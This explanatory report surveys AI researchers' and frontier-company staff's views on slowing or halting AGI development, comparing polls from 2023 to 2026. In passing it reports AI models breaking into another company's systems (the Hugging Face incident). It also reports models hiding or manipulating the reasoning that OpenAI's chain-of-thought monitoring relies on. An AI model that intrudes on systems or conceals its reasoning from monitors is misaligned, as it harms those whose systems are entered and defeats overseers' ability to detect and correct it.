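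Regulation also had support in the AAAI survey, where 61% of people who answered the ethics and safety questions chose it as a key way to make AI safer. More chose technical research (72%) and education (74%). The AAAI panel considered it morally wrong to build AI with "a significant chance of wiping out humanity", but it didn't define "significant", so the threshold is as unclear as it is with "acceptable" risk.

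### Doubts about AGI in early 2025

A halt on AGI research seems less urgent to someone who doesn't expect the research to succeed. Besides the 76% who doubted scaling, 62% of those who answered the reasoning questions thought that at least half of the techniques for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, which applies explicit logical rules instead of learning patterns from data. RTInsights reports that 84% considered neural networks alone insufficient for AGI.

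Two members of AAAI's panel disagreed about whether people expected too much of AI or too little. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Gizmodo that in much of the public debate, people took the hype as accurate. The computer scientist Henry Kautz said that most people, including AI researchers, underestimated the best systems, and that their perceptions lagged "about a year or two behind the technology".

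Events since then have mostly supported Kautz's view. When AAAI published its report, the best models succeeded half the time on software tasks that took a skilled person about an hour, and by November 2026 they did so on tasks that took up to 27 hours, according to METR.

It is harder to decide whether the 76% were wrong, because the companies did more than build larger models. They also trained models to work through problems in steps and gave them tools, including programs that check mathematical proofs. Someone who predicted that AI would need formal logic could argue that they were partly right. But in early 2025 AAAI's panel was already discussing models trained to reason, so these methods arguably belong to the "current AI approaches" that respondents doubted.

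The answer also depends on what counts as AGI. Rossi said in IBM's *Beyond big models* that "different people mean different things" by the term. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego ran a Turing test, in which participants converse with a person and a machine and decide which is human. Participants chose GPT-4.5 over the actual person 73% of the time. Johnson reports that four other academics at the university later discussed in a *Nature* comment whether AGI had arrived. A skeptic can reply that imitating a person for a few minutes requires much less than doing a person's job.

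Whether AI counts as AGI matters less to a decision about halting than it once did. Models can now break into real computer systems and do much of the work of AI research, even though there is no agreement that AGI has arrived. Researchers who opposed a halt in early 2025 because AGI seemed remote now have a much weaker reason to oppose it. But those who opposed it because of the benefits of the research may feel more strongly now, given what AI has done for mathematics. The AAAI result can't show which shift is more common.

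### Field's survey of when to build AGI

The AAAI question offered a choice between a halt and no halt. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked experts when people should build AGI, defined as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents could choose "never", "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible" or as fast as possible.

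He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Of these, 111 replied, but some did not finish. The percentages he gives for occupation fit a total of 86 people: 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 AI safety researchers and 7 others.

Most of the eight safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided, and about 36% of them (apparently five people) wanted rapid development. Field found little consensus within or between the groups. The comparison between professions is only suggestive, because one changed answer among the safety researchers would move that group's result by more than 12 percentage points.

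In Field's survey, how soon people wanted AGI was linked to whether they thought AI could be controlled. Field asked them to rate the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). People who wanted AGI soon gave it an average of 3.4, while those who never wanted AGI gave it 1.8. Field describes two clusters of opinion. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool, think people exaggerate the catastrophic risks and want AGI sooner. Others expect advanced AI to act as an agent that resists control, and they want more caution.

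The Hugging Face break-in gives each side some support. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, but only after its models had entered another company's systems. Being able to turn a model off is of limited use if nobody notices the problem in time.

About 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. A researcher can take a danger seriously and still think that others exaggerate it, so the 77% figure is poor evidence of support for a halt. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

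### Does knowing more about AI safety change people's views?

Field also tested whether experts knew common AI safety terms. The table shows the share who had never heard of each term, or had heard of it but knew nothing more about it. The last two terms come from ordinary machine learning.

| Term | Meaning | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% | 30% |
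| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% | 70% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on its training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random field | A way to represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another | 41% | 44% |

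Safety researchers knew the safety terms much better than academics and people in industry did, but knew the machine learning terms slightly less well. People who knew the safety terms better also tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but his data only weakly support this. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the survey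 came from the fellowship program that funded it, so they were not a random sample of people who know the literature.

People can understand an idea without recognizing the term for it. Although 63% of the experts were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term means. Many respondents with expertise in machine learning were also unfamiliar with technical terms from that field.

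Field's own experiment is a better test of the theory. He randomly assigned each person one of four short readings. Three warned about dangerous technology, and one of these was an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher. The fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI misuse. None of the readings changed people's views much. A few minutes of reading may be too little to change an expert's mind, and the sample was too small to detect modest effects. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that researchers would support a halt if someone explained the arguments to them.

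### GovAI's 2023 survey of safety and governance experts

Support for stopping was much stronger when the question was about a particular danger. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts conducted for the research group GovAI in spring 2023, a few weeks after the open letter that called for a six-month pause. The survey went to 92 people known for relevant work, and 51 responded, about half of whom worked at leading AI companies.

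One of the 50 statements was that companies "should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Of the 51 experts, 47 (92%) agreed, 38 of them strongly, and two disagreed. *Coordinated Pausing* gives the share who agreed as 93%. On a scale from −2 to 2, company staff averaged 1.36 and everyone else 1.91, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in such a small sample. Most company staff accepted the principle, even though their own projects might have to stop.

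The experts were less willing to restrict development before anyone had found a danger than to stop on evidence of one. Of 51 experts, 41 agreed that the computing power for the largest training runs should increase only gradually. On whether companies should not release models far more capable than any existing one, 21 of 37 agreed and six disagreed, the highest share for any statement.

Forty-four of the 51 respondents also agreed that companies should publish their views on the risks and benefits of AGI, including "the level of risk they are willing to take". More than three years later, none of the leading companies has set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

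Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement throughout the survey. "Sufficiently dangerous" is as open to interpretation as AAAI's "acceptable". Experts could agree with the statement whether they would pause over a model that gives slightly better advice on making poisons or only over one that could design a pandemic virus. The statement also leaves out how long the pause should last and who decides when it ends.

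The three surveys differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer:

| | AAAI | Field | Schuett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | 2025 | May 2023 |
| Respondents | 475, but fewer on some topics | 111, with some dropouts | 51 |
| How they joined | Open invitation to the AAAI community | Email, mainly to conference authors | Personal selection by the researchers |
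| What would stop | All AGI research | Not specified | Development at one company |
| Reason for stopping | Lack of safety mechanisms or full control | Not specified | Dangerous capabilities in a model |
| Result | About 70% opposed | No consensus on timing | 92% agreed |

Schuett and colleagues chose experts who had built careers around the risks of AGI, while AAAI's respondents came from every part of the field. That could explain much of the gap between 70% against and 92% in favor. The difference between the questions could also explain it, because a pause at one company wouldn't disrupt a university researcher's work, while a halt on all AGI research might end her project. Separating the two explanations would require asking the same people both questions.

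The GovAI survey also took place when such a pause was still hypothetical. Anthropic later made a similar promise and then dropped it, partly because of competition. The experts had agreed that a company should pause when it finds a danger, but Schuett and colleagues had not asked whether it should still pause if its rivals carry on.

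## Do AI researchers want development slowed, and have their views changed?

In October 2023, 35% of AI researchers in a large survey wanted slower progress and 39% wanted faster progress. In November 2026, a news report put support for slowing or stopping frontier development at more than half. Some researchers have probably changed their minds, but the surveys differ so much in their respondents and wording that nobody can tell how many. AI progress has also sped up, so a researcher who still prefers the pace of 2023 would now want a slowdown.

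### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published peer-reviewed work at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. They answered between October 5 and 24, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared.

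In one question, participants chose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future", assuming any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

| Preferred speed | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Four-fifths of participants chose the current speed or a modest change from it, and few wanted development to nearly stop or to speed up sharply.

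The assumption about all projects leaves out competition between them. A researcher could support a worldwide slowdown but oppose one at her own company or in her own country if competitors would carry on. Support for a unilateral slowdown was therefore probably below 35%.

The answer choices also did not include stopping AI progress altogether. Participants who wanted that would presumably have chosen "much slower", which only 5% chose. But "global AI progress" includes work such as translation and medical imaging, so someone who wanted to halt only the pursuit of AGI might have chosen "somewhat slower". The 5% is therefore compatible with the AAAI survey, in which about 30% did not oppose a halt to AGI research.

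Support for more safety research was far more common than support for slower development. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), 70% of respondents said society should prioritize research on reducing AI's risks more than it did then, and a third said "much more". If 70% wanted more safety research and 65% did not want slower progress, at least 35% must have held both views, a group as large as the one that wanted to slow down.

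### The chance of extinction, in four wordings

Participants also estimated the chance that AI would end in disaster. Everyone answered a general question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues then randomly assigned each person one of three questions about extinction.

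| What participants estimated | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence has "extremely bad" effects, such as human extinction | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

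The median in the third row is twice the median in the second, even though the outcome in the third row can't be more likely. If people can't control AI and it destroys them, then AI advances have destroyed them. The medians exaggerate the gap because people tend to answer in round numbers. The median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them choose 10% or more, and that share rose by only four percentage points between the two questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

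The 5% in the earlier comparison with British safety limits comes from this survey. Three of the four questions included a permanent loss of human power, and the general one covered any "extremely bad" outcome. Grace (2025) acknowledges in *FAQ* that it is unclear how much of the estimate is for literal extinction, and thinks the share may be low. The 5% therefore overstates the risk of death by an unknown amount.

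Wording had a much larger effect in a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues. College graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk that were almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that AI researchers made a similar error. She argues that a person who meant one in a million would probably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who had not. These points are a reasonable defense of the claim that many researchers took the danger seriously, but they are much weaker evidence that 5% is accurate.

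### Who answered the AI Impacts survey?

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey, and 15% took part. If people who feared extinction had been much more likely to respond, the estimates would be too high. To limit this bias, the team offered payment and described the topic in its invitation as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few could have quit at the questions about extinction.

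In the most useful check, Grace looked separately at participants who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was also 5%. Only about 10% of all participants had a particular interest in the topic, so AI safety specialists alone can't have produced the result.

Some groups were still underrepresented. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, and they expected fewer extreme outcomes of either kind. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also took part less often, but they rated extinction as more likely. These two imbalances push the median in opposite directions, and neither seems large enough to move it far.

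These checks are less useful for the question about speed, because someone can care little about extinction and still want AI development to slow down to protect jobs, or to speed up to improve medicine.

### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, read the survey questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required participants to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which not every researcher accepts. He also thought the survey focused on how much people should worry, while policy needs a careful analysis of each risk.

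The objection to the assumption is fair, but the assumption can't explain the 5%. It was included only in the general question, and the answers to the three questions about extinction from future AI were at least as high without it. The question about speed didn't depend on it either.

Dietterich's second point is harder to answer. He doubts that most participants analyzed the risk carefully, and the survey didn't require them to defend their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, partly because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Two people could both answer 5% while one imagined an engineered virus and the other a slow loss of control to machines.

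But a researcher can state a preference without an accurate forecast. She may have no idea how likely extinction is and still know that she would feel safer if AI advanced more slowly. The question about speed is therefore better evidence in the dispute about slowing down than the 5% extinction estimate, although it has received much less attention.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, and she suspected that busy senior people ignored the invitation. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of the chance of extremely bad outcomes. Leaving out the ethics conferences could matter more, because researchers who study AI's present harms might want slower progress for reasons unrelated to extinction.

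### The University College London survey

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) criticize AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Their own survey, which ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024, asked about attitudes instead. The full paper appeared in March 2026.

The team started with 43,325 AI papers posted to the online archive arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. They randomly chose 99,516 of the authors and emailed them, without offering payment. About 77% of the final sample worked at universities or research organizations. A quarter worked in the US, 11% in the UK and 8% in China.

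The stated response rate is 7.6%, but it counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished, and the team analyzed 4,260 responses, or about 4.3% of the people invited. Grace puts the rate at 4% and compares it with 15% for her own survey. She also notes that O'Donovan and colleagues don't appear to report trying to measure whether people who ignored the invitation held different views. The UCL team acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

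About four in ten respondents disagreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible" and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. The remaining three in ten or so took neither side.

Researchers who disagreed with that statement did not necessarily want a slowdown. Someone who was happy with the speed of AI development in 2024, or even wanted it slightly faster, could object to "as quickly as possible". The question mainly separates people who want maximum speed from everyone else, and those people were a minority even though most researchers in the field expect AI to do good.

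Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to favor rapid development. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5%, against 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable). The survey can't distinguish between two possible explanations. These respondents may expect AI to become powerful, and so expect both greater benefits and greater dangers from it. Or delay may seem pointless to them because they think AGI is coming anyway.

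### Why only 3% named existential risk

The finding that 3% named existential risk as their main worry is consistent with the AI Impacts median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction. A researcher who gives that estimate could still name misinformation as their main worry because it is already happening.

The 3% figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Researchers read 3,718 free-text replies and assigned each one up to three categories. Karanam, who did most of this work, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because more people worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. The team counted those replies separately.

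| Category | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% |
| Loss of human agency or meaning | 1.0% |

Together these categories cover at most 12% of replies, and fewer if some replies fell into two of them. That is several times the headline figure, but only about half of the nearly 25% who mentioned some kind of bad or careless use by people. It therefore remains true that most researchers' main worry in mid-2024 was not that AI would escape human control.

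Few replies mentioned the pace of development. The rapid development of ever larger models concerned 1.6% of replies, and the danger that progress might stall concerned 1.0%.

### Researchers and the public

O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. About 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public. More than a third of the public did not think AI could improve people's lives at all, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

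The two groups agreed much more closely about harms. From a list, both most often chose false information, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Researchers are more favorable to AI mainly because they expect more benefits from it, not because they see fewer dangers. The researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample from only one, which limits the comparison, although UCL's British respondents gave broadly similar answers to the rest.

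The British survey includes no comparison on speed. For the US, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The comparable figure among researchers was 35% in 2023, but researchers haven't answered the same question in the same year as the public, so the true gap is unknown.

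### Mixed feelings among AI scientists

Bao and colleagues used latent profile analysis, a statistical method, to group the 2,352 AI scientists they surveyed by similar patterns in their answers. O'Donovan and colleagues consider this survey more robust than the AI Impacts one, although only about 8% of the scientists invited took part.

| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
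| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Skeptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Among participants in the AI Impacts survey who thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

Bao and colleagues grouped scientists by their attitudes to risks and benefits, not by the policies they supported. But the number of ambivalent scientists suggests that new evidence could move many researchers toward or away from supporting a slowdown, and the events of 2026 provided plenty of evidence for and against one.

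### The November 2026 report

More than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favor slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), published in Digital Journal on November 7, 2026. This is the strongest claim so far about what researchers want. Sandle takes it as a sign that unease about the pace has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

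In 2023, more than a third of the AI Impacts participants already preferred slower progress, but a majority would be new. Even then, the headline figure would combine two very different requests, to slow down and to stop. A total of 55% could mean that 50% wanted to slow down and 5% wanted to stop, or that 15% wanted to slow down and 40% wanted to stop.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | Question | Result |
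|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading venues | Which speed of global AI progress would make you most optimistic? | 35% slower, 27% current speed, 39% faster |
| O'Donovan and colleagues (UCL) | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers posted online | Should AI be developed as quickly as possible? | About 40% disagreed, 29% agreed |
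| Bao and colleagues | Published October 2025 | 2,352 AI scientists | How large are AI's risks and benefits? | 41% saw both as high, 21% were positive |
| Survey reported by Sandle | Reported November 2026 | AI researchers | Slowing or stopping frontier AI development | More than half in favor |

### How much of the difference is changed minds?

The apparent rise in the table from 35% to more than 50% in three years could have occurred without anyone changing their preferred speed. In 2023, 27% of participants wanted progress to continue at its current rate and 35% wanted it slower, so 62% wanted it no faster than it was. Progress has since sped up, about twofold at Anthropic on METR's estimate. If all of the 62% kept the same preferred speed and believed that AI now moves faster, they would all now answer "slower".

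That is an upper limit on this effect, since some people judge speed by how well society is coping, and they may have become used to a faster pace or even want more of it. The calculation still shows that a majority in favor of slowing down in 2026 would not be surprising, even if researchers' underlying values had hardly changed.

Wording could account for much of the remaining difference. The 2023 question concerned all AI progress, while the 2026 report concerns the frontier, where most academics have no projects to lose. The five polls of US adults, all from the same year, differed by as much as 22 percentage points, which is more than the gap between 35% and a bare majority. Pollsters' methods may explain part of that range as well.

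AI researchers are also subject to such effects. Grace and colleagues asked some participants when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every job. Although the two ideas are nearly equivalent, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for jobs.

Survey results also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzed a forecasting survey in which three-quarters of participants gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. In the AI Impacts survey, only 38% gave at least 10%. Epoch AI describes the forecasters, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals whose views are common in the AI safety community. A survey of mostly such people would probably find far more support for slowing development than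 a survey of researchers who publish at conferences.

Even with a perfect list of researchers, a survey's result can be skewed by who chooses to answer. Suppose 35% of researchers want slower progress, and 22% of them answer a survey, compared with 11% of the rest. The overall response rate would be about 15%, the same as in the AI Impacts survey, but 52% of respondents would favor slowing down. A survey on a topic that is constantly in the news, with an invitation that mentions danger, could easily produce an imbalance of that size. Worried researchers could also be underrepresented if they have left the field or fear for their jobs.

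Voluntary statements are an extreme case of selection bias, because only people who agree sign them. The 1,171 company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* show that many insiders want the ability to slow AI development, but the signatures don't show what share of their colleagues agree.

### Evidence that views do change

The best evidence that researchers' views have changed comes from questions that AI Impacts repeated across its surveys. The share of researchers who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Most of that rise came before ChatGPT's release, so the publicity of 2023 doesn't fully explain it.

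Researchers' median estimate of the chance that advanced AI leads to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. From 2022 to 2023, the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of participants who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, so expecting advanced AI sooner doesn't necessarily mean expecting it to go worse.

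The results from 2016, 2019 and 2022 show no clear trend in AI researchers' fear. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked authors from two of the same conferences a similar question and obtained a median of 2%. Comparing only that result with the 2022 one would misleadingly suggest that fear had more than doubled.

None of the dated surveys in the table reflects the events of 2026, and UCL's fieldwork ended before reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The AI Impacts participants expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. AI has since solved such problems, decades earlier than they forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts were more accurate than the public but still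 expected too little progress.

Concern about automated research already had some basis before 2026. AI Impacts asked survey participants about the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technology would advance more than ten times as fast within five years. The median answer gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly right. Many researchers had thus already accepted the reasoning behind the calls to slow down, and what changed in 2026 was how soon it might apply. Some of them probably now favor a slowdown for that reason, but no published figure separates them from people who answered a different question.

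### What a repeated question would add

The simplest remedy is to ask authors from the same six venues the 2023 speed question again, unchanged, so that neither the wording nor the choice of venues could explain a difference. A survey team would need about 1,500 answers each time to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 40%, and AI Impacts and UCL have both shown that this is feasible. AI Impacts ran another edition of its survey in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". Even if that edition included the speed question, it was too early to measure the effect of the 2026 break-ins.

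A repeat of this kind would still compare different people. Thousands of researchers have joined the field since 2023, and if they are more cautious than those already in it, the average could shift without anyone changing their mind. Surveying the same people twice would show how many changed their views, and in which direction. If 1,000 researchers answered twice and the number who wanted slower progress rose from 350 to 500, 150 people might have moved toward slowing down and none away from it, or 300 might have moved toward it and 150 away. In the second case, opinion would be much less settled, and the next incident or breakthrough could reverse the result.

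*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of this sort, which track what computer scientists, economists and other experts expect from AI. Regular surveys would also show whether opinion changed after a particular event, such as the Hugging Face break-in, and whether it later changed back. But panel members drop out over time, and those who stay may pay more attention to AI than their colleagues do.

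The old question would also need a second one alongside it, because "current speed" means a faster pace now than it did in 2023. The second question could ask whether researchers would prefer the 2023 pace, the present pace or something faster, with a stop as a separate choice. It could also drop the assumption that every project slows down equally, and ask what researchers would want if their own country had to slow down first.

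## What do people working at frontier AI companies ask for?

Most of the researchers in the large surveys work at universities and do not develop frontier models. Staff at the leading companies have mostly expressed their views in anonymous interviews, a signed statement, essays and one widely read resignation. They usually ask for a slowdown across all companies, or for the means to carry one out. Few of the best-known calls are for an immediate stop.

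### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews about automated AI research with 25 of the 182 people invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven participants worked at a frontier company, which the paper defines as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI, and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, including five doctoral students. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

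Twenty of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen thought it would amplify other risks by improving every ability at once, and 17 feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. But 16 also doubted, at some point in the conversation, that AI improving AI would lead to explosive growth. The two views are compatible, because a danger may deserve urgent attention even if it is unlikely.

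Company and university researchers disagreed about how hard it would be to automate their work. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 12 of the 21 people with a clear view expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Most current company staff saw a straightforward path to this. Academics more often expected a major obstacle, such as AI models being unable to produce or recognize groundbreaking ideas.

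Interviewees explained the split in several ways. Company staff have seen models surpass expectations firsthand. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, which have a reason to exaggerate because they must impress investors. One doctoral student said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Progress since the interviews partly supports the company researchers' view. AI now does much of the research at Anthropic, although people are still better at choosing a direction.

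Half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep their best AI-research models for themselves, and a fifth expected public release. The paper's abstract reports a higher share, with 17 of 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. People who expected this usually cited competition and scarce computing power. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might produce research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries, in which case selling that computing to customers would make little sense. Others said companies need the revenue.

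Interviewees were also divided on red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments when a system crosses them. A precise limit, such as a test score, is easier to enforce but may miss the real danger, while "autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the danger but hard to measure. One company researcher called checking compliance "a nightmare", and another thought that limits set now would look silly later and hold back useful work. Almost everyone favored more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. These reports would matter most if companies keep their best models private, because outsiders would otherwise have no way to see that a system was approaching a red line.

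The list of questions did not include whether development should slow down or pause, so the 20 worried researchers may or may not support either. Ten of the 25 joined through personal contacts or recommendations, some of them from an AI safety fellowship that also funded the study. Recruiting this way may have raised the level of concern in the sample. The seven current employees are too few to represent five companies.

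### The statement of July 2026

The following summer, AI company staff warned in *Pacing the Frontier* that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI abilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control them. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore publicly asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" in automated AI development.

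The request is only for tools, so someone could sign it without wanting a slowdown in July 2026, or ever. The text doesn't specify what would trigger the tools' use, who would decide, how fast development could go, or when a limit would be lifted. It commits neither the companies nor the signatories to anything. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of slowing down later.

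Some signatories' comments go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind, expected enormous benefits but wanted tools for pacing the riskiest abilities to be ready before anyone needs them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that the plan would work only if it were international and that a bad version could make things worse. Only about 7% of signatories had added a comment by September, so we can't tell from these remarks how many agree with Wildeford's description.

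The statement had 1,134 signatories on July 28, the day it appeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The count was 1,171 a day later, 1,224 by August 11 and 1,386 by September 19, so more than four-fifths of the final signatories had signed on the first day. Only 162 more people signed between August 11 and September 19, a rise of 13%, although that period included the most dramatic warnings of the year.

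### What signatures can and can't measure

The signatories were self-selected, and *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't give the number of people who could have signed. The 1,386 signatories would be 28% of eligible employees if there were 5,000, or 7% if there were 20,000. The percentage also depends on which employees are counted. All staff would include salespeople and lawyers, so the share of researchers who signed would be more relevant to what the people building the models think.

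Even if the share of employees who signed were known, it would not measure support for the statement. An employee who didn't sign may have disagreed, agreed but feared the consequences, or never read it. Signing was probably easiest at OpenAI and Anthropic, since Field notes that both companies formally endorsed the statement. Some employees there may have signed because their managers had. An anonymous survey would reduce these pressures and also count opponents. It could also distinguish between people who want only the tools, people who would slow down if rivals did, and people who would slow down now.

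But the signatures show who is willing to be named, which a survey can't. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These people influence how fast their companies work, and each can now see that senior people at rival companies accept the same premise. Schulman gave this as his reason for signing. A company that might slow down if others did needs to know that its competitors are willing to discuss slowing down, and named signatures are better evidence of that than an anonymous percentage.

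### The warnings of September 2026

On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went beyond the July request. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He was particularly worried about OpenAI's main method of monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish that reasoning during training, so that the model has no incentive to hide bad intentions there.

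The method is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers adopted shared safety requirements. He wanted those requirements to become widely mandatory, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them, and he urged governments to coordinate internationally. He promised that OpenAI would unilaterally withhold further scaling "as needed", but did not say what would make this necessary.

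He did not want research to stop, because more capable AI could help defend computer systems against other AI, and many advances in alignment had come from general progress. OpenAI still directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that the company announced it had built an "automated research intern" on the day his essay appeared.

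Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight. He had worked for three years on the first stage of model training, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He considered their safety work inadequate under such competitive pressure, though Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he did not call it fake. He also did not think private companies should make this decision alone.

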